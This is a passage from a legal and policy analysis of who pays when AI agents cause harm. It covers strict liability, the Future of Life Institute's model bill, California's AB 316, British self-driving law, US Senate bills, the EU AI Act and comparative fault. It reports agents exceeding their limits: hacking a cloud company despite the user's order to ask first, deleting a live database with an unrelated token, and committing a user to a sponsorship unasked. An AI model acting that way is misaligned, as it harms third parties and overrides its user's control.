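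Strict liability would also spare victims the difficult task of finding out whether the training, the built-in instructions or Alice's request had led to the hack. Members of IMDA's group added that clear liability could make people more confident about using agents, and encourage companies to limit what their products do and to improve safeguards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

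None of these arguments depends on how much freedom the user gave the agent. Under a general rule of strict liability, Company Y would owe the same amount if Alice had dictated every step and the assistant had hacked the servers anyway. Discretion may still increase the residual loss to assign, because an agent that picks its own steps can do more harm that nobody could have prevented by taking care.

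### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of powerful AI, has drafted a much narrower rule that any American state could adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would have to pay for all catastrophic harm the model caused, without proof of fault or defect. It could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

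The bill defines catastrophic harm as the death of at least 100 people, substantial injury to at least 500, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported harm close to that scale in the gym case, the Davos sponsorship, the PocketOS deletion or the attack on the software maintainer.

But the bill also lets victims add up harm over twelve months. If a fault in one model destroyed $50,000 of property at each of 20,001 small businesses, the total would pass $1 billion and the developer would owe all of it. If the fault struck only 19,999 businesses, they could recover nothing under the bill. A business owner could not know whether she had a claim until thousands of others had counted their losses. She would also need a court to treat deleted data as property, a term the bill does not define.

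#### Who would pay under the bill

The bill covers developers that control a frontier model and have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run. The figure is in square brackets, so each legislature could choose its own. Because the threshold applies to the company's training runs rather than to the model that caused the harm, a company that had once crossed it would also be liable for its smaller models if they were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A newcomer that trained an equally powerful model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold would not be covered.

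The bill exempts everyone else, including companies that build agents on the model, deployers, users, cloud hosts and universities. If the hack in the Singapore hypothetical had shut down a hospital network, the model developer would pay under the bill, and Company Y would not, even if it had removed a step that required Alice's approval. Y could still be liable in negligence, because the bill leaves other law intact. But the model developer could not use a contract to shift its own liability under the bill to Y. Pillsbury wants to move risk from the customer to the company that supplied the agent, whereas the bill would move it to the model developer instead.

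#### The institute's reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which remain risky even with safeguards. It adds that victims cannot prove what happened inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model.

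The institute also argues that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. This is a weaker reason for strict liability than the comparison with blasting, which concerns harm that would happen even with reasonable care. A company that fails to take reasonable care is already negligent. If negligence is hard to prove, a legislature could make proof easier, for example by requiring the company to show that it was careful.

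The bill has a separate rule for developers that release a model's weights, the trained numbers that allow other people to run it. They would be liable for five years for catastrophic harm caused by any copy or descendant of the model, but only if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. The parties would therefore again dispute how generally to describe a risk. If a criminal removed the model's safety training and used it to attack a power grid, the developer could call the attack a freak event, and the victims would answer that people are known to remove safety training from open models.

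People with smaller losses would have to rely on the institute's companion bill on product liability. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the bill would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model, unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters it. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, with each one's share reflecting its contribution to the harm. But victims would have to show that the model was defective.

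### The case against strict liability

The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on a technology as useful as AI. The traditional American test, in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, supports him. It lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, including whether people commonly do it and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Because almost everybody drives, courts don't treat driving as abnormally dangerous, even though it injures far more people than blasting does. Using an AI assistant to book gym classes seems more like driving than blasting.

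A supporter of strict liability could reply that very few companies train frontier models, no matter how many people use them. Calo's doubt is also about courts, and the Future of Life Institute's bill avoids it by having the legislature declare the activity abnormally dangerous. His doubt is a good reason not to expect judges to impose strict liability on their own, but it is a weaker objection to a statute. Legislators may, however, be just as reluctant to burden something their voters find useful.

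#### Liability without a clear limit

Members of IMDA's group worried that strict liability for agents would have no clear boundary. A demolition firm knows roughly how far the rocks will fly and who lives within range, but Company Y's assistant can reach almost anything on the internet, so Y cannot describe its worst possible accident. Some companies might stay out of a market rather than accept such a risk.

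To limit the liability, the group considered having a legislature set a maximum amount, restrict the rule to high-risk uses, or apply it only when a business sells to consumers. It also considered limiting liability by proximity, measured in "hops" from the agent. In the hypothetical, Z might be one hop away and the people whose data leaked might be two. A one-hop limit would then compensate a cloud company for its downtime and give nothing to the victims of identity theft. A maximum amount would also leave victims to bear any loss above it.

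#### Careless users and careful companies

The group's other main worry was moral hazard. If Company Y pays for every loss, Alice has less reason to tell her assistant to ask first. By Hay and Spier's reasoning, moral hazard matters more for a wealthy bank than for Alice. A law can also make a provider strictly liable without releasing a careless user. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, leaves negligence claims against users in place.

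Some members also feared that strict liability would discourage investment in safety because it treats a developer that tested its model thoroughly the same as one that did not. This is less convincing if the developer can afford to pay damages. Each accident that testing prevents saves the developer money, so a careful developer should end up paying less. Other members replied that care should not excuse a company that sold an agent knowing it was unpredictable.

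#### Smaller developers

A large company can spread a $10 million judgment over millions of customers, but the same judgment could destroy a start-up. A rule that covered everyone who sells an agent might therefore leave the market to a few large companies. It would also do little for victims when a small company went bankrupt before paying them.

However, strict liability doesn't necessarily hurt small companies. If the institute is right about how frontier developers use contracts, a start-up that builds an agent on somebody else's model may already bear the risk of faults it can't repair. Strict liability would help that start-up if it fell on the model developer, but hurt it if it fell on whoever sold the finished agent. The objection about small companies is therefore about whom to make liable, and is only sometimes a reason to reject strict liability itself.

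### California's ban on blaming the AI

California made a more modest change with AB 316. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the website Humanoid Liability. It adds a section to the state's Civil Code that bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, so it includes agents.

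AB 316 does not limit the defendant's other arguments. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault (share of the blame) of other people or companies.

Suppose the gym case had happened in Los Angeles, a company had sold Andrew his agent, and the displaced member could overcome the other obstacles to a claim. The company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had cancelled the booking on its own. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the missing check in the gym's software, that the booking company was to blame for it, or that Andrew had encouraged the shortcut. Andrew could argue that an ordinary customer would never expect a booking agent to cancel a stranger's place, and that its maker should have required his approval.

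The argument that the law bans can be very close to those it permits. A company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can offer evidence that no reasonable company could have predicted what the agent would do, because that concerns foreseeability. A competent lawyer will make the second argument. The law still prevents a company from treating Matthias's responsibility gap as a complete defence. It would also stop a Californian company from arguing, as Air Canada seemed to, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

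AB 316 denies the same defense to both the provider and the user, so it does not determine which of them bears the loss. It also does not create strict liability, so the victim still bears the loss if every defendant took reasonable care and the agent had no defect.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Unlike California, Britain has chosen which party is responsible, but only for vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how it drives. The entity must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

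The person who could take the wheel becomes the "user-in-charge". While the vehicle is driving itself, this person commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive and have other duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured. If the user needs to take over, the vehicle issues a transition demand. The immunity ends a set period after the demand, whether or not the user has taken over.

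The company has to keep the vehicle up to the required standard and give regulators information about its safety. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

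#### Who compensates the victim

The user's immunity covers driving offences but not damages, which fall under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. An owner who tampers with the software or knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update can lose some of this protection.

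A pedestrian with a broken leg therefore does not have to work out whether a sensor or a line of code caused the injury. The companies argue about that later, at their own expense. IMDA's group discussed a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which one company would compensate the victim first and then seek contributions from the others. The group expected some difficulty in choosing which company would pay first.

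#### Why cars are easier than general-purpose agents

The British scheme follows the principle behind Pillsbury's argument, since responsibility moves to a company as the machine takes control. But giving the machine some freedom is not enough to shift responsibility. A person who must watch the road while using a driver-assistance system is still the driver, even if the car does nearly all the steering. Similarly, a provider that tells its customers to supervise an agent could fairly argue that the customers bear the risk, provided that supervision is realistic.

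Control of a car also passes at a definite moment. The self-driving feature is on or off, and the vehicle can record when it signalled the user to take over. Alice's handover to the assistant has no such definite moment. She sets a goal, adds a warning, grants some permissions and goes to bed, though she could interrupt the assistant at any point if she were awake.

The government can compare a self-driving vehicle with a careful and competent human driver because driving is one task, which people have done for more than a century, but nobody has an equivalent standard for getting a client into Davos. The victim of a road accident can also usually identify the vehicle from its number plate and find an insurer, because insurance was compulsory long before cars could drive themselves, whereas the gym member who lost a place might never have discovered that an agent was involved.

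The comparison is closer for some narrow agents. A legislature could authorise agents that only pay invoices, set a standard for checking new bank details, and require each provider to accept responsibility while its agent was making payments. That would be much harder for a personal assistant that can do anything its user can do on a computer.

### Washington's preference for liability

President Trump's administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

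Bessent's sentence, taken literally, describes strict liability, which in most cases would be a new rule. Under existing negligence law, creators are liable only for what they build carelessly, and product liability usually requires a defect. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

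The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all harm, and threatened unspecified consequences. Ten days earlier, Roll Call reports, AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Neither the warning nor the commitment gives a victim grounds to sue.

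### Four federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap, which would give victims very different rights.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Even a developer that had taken "all possible care" would be strictly liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. The definition of a developer is wide enough to cover both the company that trained a model and the one that built an agent on it.

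Two definitions in the bill come close to adopting the argument about discretion. A product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, so a company could not easily treat a surprising step as separate from its product. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product, and using it as the developer intended does not count as either. If the developer has not specified an intended use, a court infers one from how the developer marketed and distributed the product. A company that advertises an assistant for everyday errands could hardly accuse Alice of misuse for letting it choose the steps.

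The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, neither of which Europe's new product liability directive compensates on its own. Heyneman could bring a claim over his Davos invoice, and would probably argue that an agent should ask before promising money. PocketOS's right to sue is less clear. The bill provides for liability for harm to businesses and defines claimants to include companies, but its section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If Congress wants companies to be able to sue, it should add them to that list.

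A developer's contracts could not unreasonably limit this liability. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent. Under the bill, anyone who uses an AI system is a deployer, even if the use is personal, so Alice might have to pay for harm caused by Company Y's defective product after Y went bankrupt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, an official summary, says that a deployer in this position may seek reimbursement from the developer. That right is worth little against a bankrupt company. Hay and Spier instead recommended that the manufacturer cover what its customers cannot pay.

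The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The bill was still gaining co-sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation.

#### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and explain its known limitations. As introduced, the bill would override claims under state law, except for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use. According to NBC News, a developer that was reckless or engaged in wilful misconduct would also not be immune.

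Lummis said that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". This makes sense for a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis and can reject it, but less sense for a professional whose agent has broad discretion. If a lawyer's agent works overnight, choosing its own steps, and misses a deadline, the client could sue the lawyer for relying on the agent, but the company that built it might owe nothing for the error.

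#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced this bill on 1 October 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires proof of intent and is the law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

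Under the bill described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Before the plan was announced, Roll Call had described it as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. The developer test that 葉 reports is easier to satisfy than recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

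If California's allegations about the Hugging Face attack are true, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and removed safeguards anyway, so it would have difficulty avoiding liability under this bill. Alice would not be liable, because she had no idea that her assistant would hack anything. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable either, so the bill would not change who bears the losses that occur despite those safeguards. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help Heyneman or the software maintainer.

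#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. According to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, it is a discussion draft, which Trahan published for comment before introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the four proposals, this one responds most directly to Weil's warning.

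| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must prove | The Singapore hypothetical if everyone took care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill, 2025) | The developer; sometimes the deployer | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | The developer pays if the hack shows a defect |
| RISE Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Usually the professional who used the AI | To sue the developer, an exception such as recklessness or fraud | No effect, because Alice was not providing professional services |
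| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced October 2026) | The developer or the operator | Missing safeguards and actual or expected knowledge for a developer; actual knowledge for an operator | The victims bear the loss |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft, October 2026) | The developer | Harm by the agent, but not carelessness | The developer pays |

On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI bills listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The two 2025 bills had therefore not become law by then.

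Senators have also been negotiating a broader bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could remove California's ban on the autonomy defence. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

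### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers and deployers before anything goes wrong. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system, but the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, as IMDA notes in its paper. Alice and Andrew would therefore have no duties as deployers.

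The most detailed duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruiting and assessing a person's credit. The provider of a recruitment agent must manage the agent's risks, keep technical documentation, and design the agent to log events and allow human oversight. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor its work, and keep any logs the employer controls for at least six months. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

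The Act does not give an injured person a right to damages, but it can help them prove a claim under other law. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects an applicant because it misread her CV. If the provider built the agent without usable logs, or the employer assigned nobody to watch it, a national court could treat that breach of duty as evidence of carelessness. German law also allows some claims for breach of a rule meant to protect individuals. Where the new product liability directive applies, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume a defect.

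A customer can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is used for. If an employer buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, it may turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become its provider under the Act. The employer would then bear more responsibility because it used the agent more broadly than the supplier intended. Pillsbury's argument supports the opposite conclusion, but it assumes that the supplier offered an agent for the job.

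Most booking, shopping and coding agents are not high-risk under the Act, so the detailed duties would have added little to claims over the gym, Davos or PocketOS incidents. A claimant can rely on a duty only if it applied when the harm occurred, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to connect such duties more closely with damages. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Victims would still have had to show fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. A European company whose agent deletes its business data therefore has to prove its claim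 under its contract or national law, and how much help it gets with evidence depends on the country.

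## Dividing fault among developer, provider, deployer and user

Under comparative fault, a judge or jury gives each party that contributed to the harm a percentage of the blame. A court that hears a claim over an AI agent can therefore divide fault between the provider and its customer.

An American jury has already divided fault between the driver and the maker of a partly automated car. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida using the company's Autopilot software dropped his phone, looked for it on the floor, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. The crash killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible, although he had settled and was no longer a defendant. Tesla's 33 per cent came to about $43 million in compensation, and the jury added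 $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July the case was before a federal appeals court.

The driver was supposed to be watching the road, so his 67 per cent share of the fault is a poor guide to the share a jury would assign to someone who left an agent to work overnight.

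### Who pays when one party cannot

Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss to a stranger who did nothing wrong. A jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the provider, 30 per cent on the deployer, and 20 per cent on the user, a self-employed consultant who gave the agent its task.

Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The stranger has to collect $50,000 from the provider, $30,000 from the deployer and $20,000 from the user.

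Under joint and several liability, the stranger can collect the whole $100,000 from any of them, which the New Zealand Law Commission says often leads to "a race to the deepest pocket". A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. If the provider pays everything, it can recover $30,000 from the deployer and $20,000 from the user. FindLaw notes that some courts divide contribution equally instead of by fault, so each of the three would pay $33,333.

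The two rules produce the same final result as long as everyone can pay and contribution follows fault, but they differ if the deployer is insolvent.

| Rule, with the deployer insolvent | Stranger receives | Provider's final cost | User's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several; the stranger collects from the provider | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
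| Joint and several; the stranger collects from the user | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided by fault | $100,000 | $71,429 | $28,571 |

Under several liability, the stranger bears the loss of the missing $30,000. Joint and several liability shifts that loss to whichever defendant the stranger pursues, unless the law also divides it. Brewer's *Where Is the Principle of Fairness* describes a model law for American states, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, which divides an uncollectible share among everyone at fault. In the example, the provider and the user would split the $30,000 in the ratio 50 to 20.

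How much the stranger recovers therefore depends heavily on the state. Arizona abandoned joint and several liability for most cases in 1987, as Mendelson explains. Other states keep it only for defendants with a large share of the fault. In New Hampshire, according to *Sidestepping the Repeal of Joint and Several Liability a Case Study*, a defendant less than 50 per cent at fault owes only its own share, so the provider in the example, at exactly 50 per cent, could owe the full damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that 51 per cent is another common threshold. Under that threshold, the provider would owe only $50,000, and the stranger would recover $30,000 less than in New Hampshire.

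The rules also differ for users harmed by their own agents. Under pure comparative fault, a user who loses $100,000 and is 20 per cent to blame recovers $80,000. But most states bar claimants who bear most of the fault, and Marquette Law School points out that the Tesla driver would usually have recovered nothing if he had been injured himself. English law has no such bar. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Pinsent Masons quotes the panel's view that a user's carelessness, such as ignoring warnings or failing to intervene when errors first appear, can reduce the developer's liability but cannot eliminate it.

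Contribution also lets a deployer compensate a victim first and pursue its supplier later. In an example from the statement, described in Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool with a defect that harms a patient. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from the developer.

### The "what" and the "how"

These rules apply once a court has set the percentages of fault, but they do not cover how to set them. Yao proposes a method based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together by making plans that fit each other. An agent behaves as if it shared plans with its user, though Yao does not claim that software does so in Bratman's sense. Users therefore trust it and supervise it less closely, and harm can follow when its steps no longer match anything the user planned.

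Yao classifies each stage of an interaction by who does the planning. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product liability applies if the tool is faulty. In joint planning, the user typically controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". These roles can also be reversed, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted to the court the cases ChatGPT gave them. In autonomous drift, which Yao calls a "computational frolic", the agent replaces the user's goal with another, and only the developer is responsible for the result. Yao's example is a chatbot companion that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, though he never asked for this.

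An agent with broad discretion usually falls under joint planning, where Yao applies the test for independent contractors. Under that test, the user is generally not liable for the means the agent chooses, and the company that let the agent choose them without limits should be liable.

Since nobody can sue the software as a contractor, Yao compares the developer to a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools and failed to restrict their use. This argument rests on careless design, so the victim still has to show that a reasonable safeguard was missing.

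### Reading the log

Yao's main evidence is the log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and approvals. A court would first check that a person had set a goal. It would then ask, as in the gym case, whether the harmful step served that goal, stayed within the agent's permissions and, if it was risky, had the user's approval.

PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, is not among Yao's cases, but most of these questions can be answered from its founder's account. PocketOS set the goal, which was a routine job in its test environment. When the agent met a mismatched credential, it deleted a storage volume to get past the problem. This was a terrible way to pursue the assigned goal, but the agent was still pursuing it, so the deletion belongs under joint planning rather than drift. The agent left the authorised task when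 it stopped working on the credential and used a token from an unrelated file. Nobody had approved the deletion, which could not be reversed by ordinary means.

It is harder to decide whether the agent had permission to delete the volume. The token allowed the deletion, but PocketOS had created it to manage web domains and had not given it to the agent. If permission covers everything the agent could access, the deletion was permitted and PocketOS looks more at fault, but it was unauthorised if permission covers only what PocketOS intended to allow. A court would have to choose between these definitions before it could use the log to answer the question.

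The log would also contain little about Railway, the hosting company. Railway's decision to let programs delete volumes without a delay was part of the cause, but it came before the agent started work. A record of one run can show where the agent went wrong, but much of the evidence about fault lies in earlier design choices.

#### A vague instruction

Suppose Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, had told the agent to do whatever it took to get him into Davos. The log would contain the goal, an obvious connection between the goal and the sponsorship, and permission to send messages. It would contain no evidence that the agent went beyond its task, because the task arguably included buying a way in.

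Yao accepts that a broad instruction can support opposite conclusions, and would ask whether the agent presented the sponsorship to the user before committing him to it. That is a sensible rule, but it rests on a general duty to confirm large commitments rather than on the instruction itself. The log can show whether the agent asked, but not what Heyneman meant by the instruction.

Users also have an incentive to give vague instructions, because the less a user says about how to do the task, the more he resembles the client of an independent contractor, and the less he is liable for. Yao limits this incentive by assigning some fault to a user who knowingly grants blanket authority. But a user who considered the danger and accepted it could then be liable for more than one who never thought about it.

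*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging the developer by what the agent was like when released, and the user by what he did with an agent of that kind. Shortwave, the company behind Heyneman's agent, would then be responsible for any tendency the agent had to close deals without asking. Heyneman would be responsible for giving it an open-ended order if he knew about that tendency. This approach avoids rewarding vague instructions, but a court would still have to decide what percentage to assign to each kind of fault.

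### A clear instruction that the agent ignored

The Singapore hypothetical describes the opposite case. Alice had told her assistant to ask before any high-impact action, such as accessing sensitive data she had not authorised. It hacked into cloud company Z's servers anyway while she slept. IMDA's working group considered what each actor controlled, and then what reasonable care could have required of that actor.

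| Actor | Area of control | What care could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it does so |
| Maker of the browser tool | How the agent's clicks reach a website | Possibly blocking sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
| Company Y, the provider | Built-in instructions, tools, approval features | Testing whether the agent obeys users and the law; giving users a way to oversee it |
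| Alice | Her request, its limits, monitoring | Telling the agent to ask first, which she did; possibly watching it |
| Cloud company Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had; possibly measures to keep agents out |
| People whose data leaked | Where they stored their documents | Nothing |

The group generally agreed that an actor would be at fault if it installed too few safeguards in the area it controlled. It did not conclude that any of these actors had done so, and it did not assign percentages of fault.

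Alice has the strongest defense of those who might have to pay. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly. The agent also wrote in its reasoning that it should consult her, which helps her because it suggests that a better-worded warning would have made no difference.

Company Y looks more exposed to liability because it could have tested whether its agent obeyed such warnings. But it might owe the victims nothing even if it had been careless. A negligence claim in Singapore requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and the group worried that a duty to Z and its customers would amount to a duty to the whole world. One answer was that companies intend their agents for use at scale and already have to patch security flaws, though the group thought a duty to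 Z and its customers would need limits.

The members disagreed about how much to expect of the model developer. Some would require it to deal only with general risks, such as invented facts or data leaks, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. A company that applies the model to a particular job would have to handle that job's risks. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model's behaviour, so it should take strong precautions itself. The second view seems to fit the hack better, because a tendency to break into computers is dangerous in almost any job.

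They also disagreed about how to treat unexpected harm. Some applied the rule that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, so a company that could foresee financial losses from its trading agent's bad trades could be liable if the agent stole from other users' accounts instead. Others went further and argued that everyone who builds or uses agents knows they are unpredictable and has accepted that risk. But if Alice accepted the risk merely by using the product, this argument hardly helps to divide the loss, because it applies to everyone in the chain except the victims.

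### Proving who was at fault

Members of IMDA's group also disagreed about evidence. Some thought the difficulty of proving fault was a familiar problem that courts could manage, while others thought AI was a unique case.

The company most likely to be sued often holds the best records. In the Tesla case, the company said it did not have key data from the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the victims' side recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The victims of an agent that runs in the cloud would have no chip to examine and would depend on the provider's logs, which is why Yao would let courts hold missing logs against the company.

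Company Y may also refuse to hand over its code because it is a trade secret, and even if the claimant obtains it, an expert will charge a lot to examine it. The model is harder to assess than the code, because its behaviour depends on its training data, and no fixed number of examples makes a model properly trained. Some members of IMDA's group considered it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong.

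A claimant may not always need the underlying data to establish fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without access to that data. Similarly, a court could infer that something was wrong with an assistant that hacks a cloud company to book a class. But this inference doesn't show whether Company Y or the model developer was at fault. It is most useful to a victim who can collect the full amount from either and leave the two to argue about contribution.

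#### Runs that nobody can repeat

An agent may take different steps when an investigator reruns the task, and by then the website may have changed or the provider may have updated the model. Experts could instead run the task many times in a copy of the original environment, with and without the missing safeguard. If the agent hacked Z in eight of 1,000 runs without a confirmation step and in one of 1,000 with it, the step would probably have prevented the hack that happened. This test requires the original model, the tools and a replica of Z's servers, and the victims may have none of them.

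According to IMDA's paper, the agent's written reasoning may omit steps that led to the decision, so the passage that seems to clear Alice could be misleading.

Some claims also depend on what a person knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical failure led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court decided whether one side had known of the mistake by looking at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader aware of the circumstances would have thought. The majority's approach works badly for an agent that makes its own plan, because the agent's programmer may never have considered anything like the harmful step.

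#### Open-weight models

A developer that hosts its model can monitor it, correct it and cut off a dangerous customer. It gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, because others can then retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see it. Axios raises the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud, and asks which company should pay if the agent harms someone else.

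The developer of an open-weight model can fairly say that it could not have stopped the agent when the harm occurred, so its share of the fault should depend mainly on what it did before release, including its training, testing and warnings. The companies that modified, hosted or deployed the model had later opportunities to prevent the harm, and will usually hold whatever logs exist. If one of them is a small firm with no money, the victim would bear that firm's share of the loss under several liability.

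Open weights make some evidence easier to obtain, because an expert who knows which version the agent used can test that exact model thousands of times without the developer's permission. The training data may still be secret, and the expert would also need any changes the deployer made.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

Even with good evidence, jurors may want to blame the AI, which cannot be assigned fault on a verdict form. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They gave 199 Americans with university degrees, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, two of four scenarios each, all involving a loss of $100,000.

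In one scenario, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a kidney condition was hospitalised after he followed an AI diet plan and also fasted on a friend's advice. In a third, an unpublished novel leaked after an editor uploaded it to a chatbot. In the last, which resembles the PocketOS case, a restaurant owner gave an AI system the password to a server he shared with a neighbour and asked it to fix his slow website. It deleted the neighbour's business records without asking. The neighbour managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

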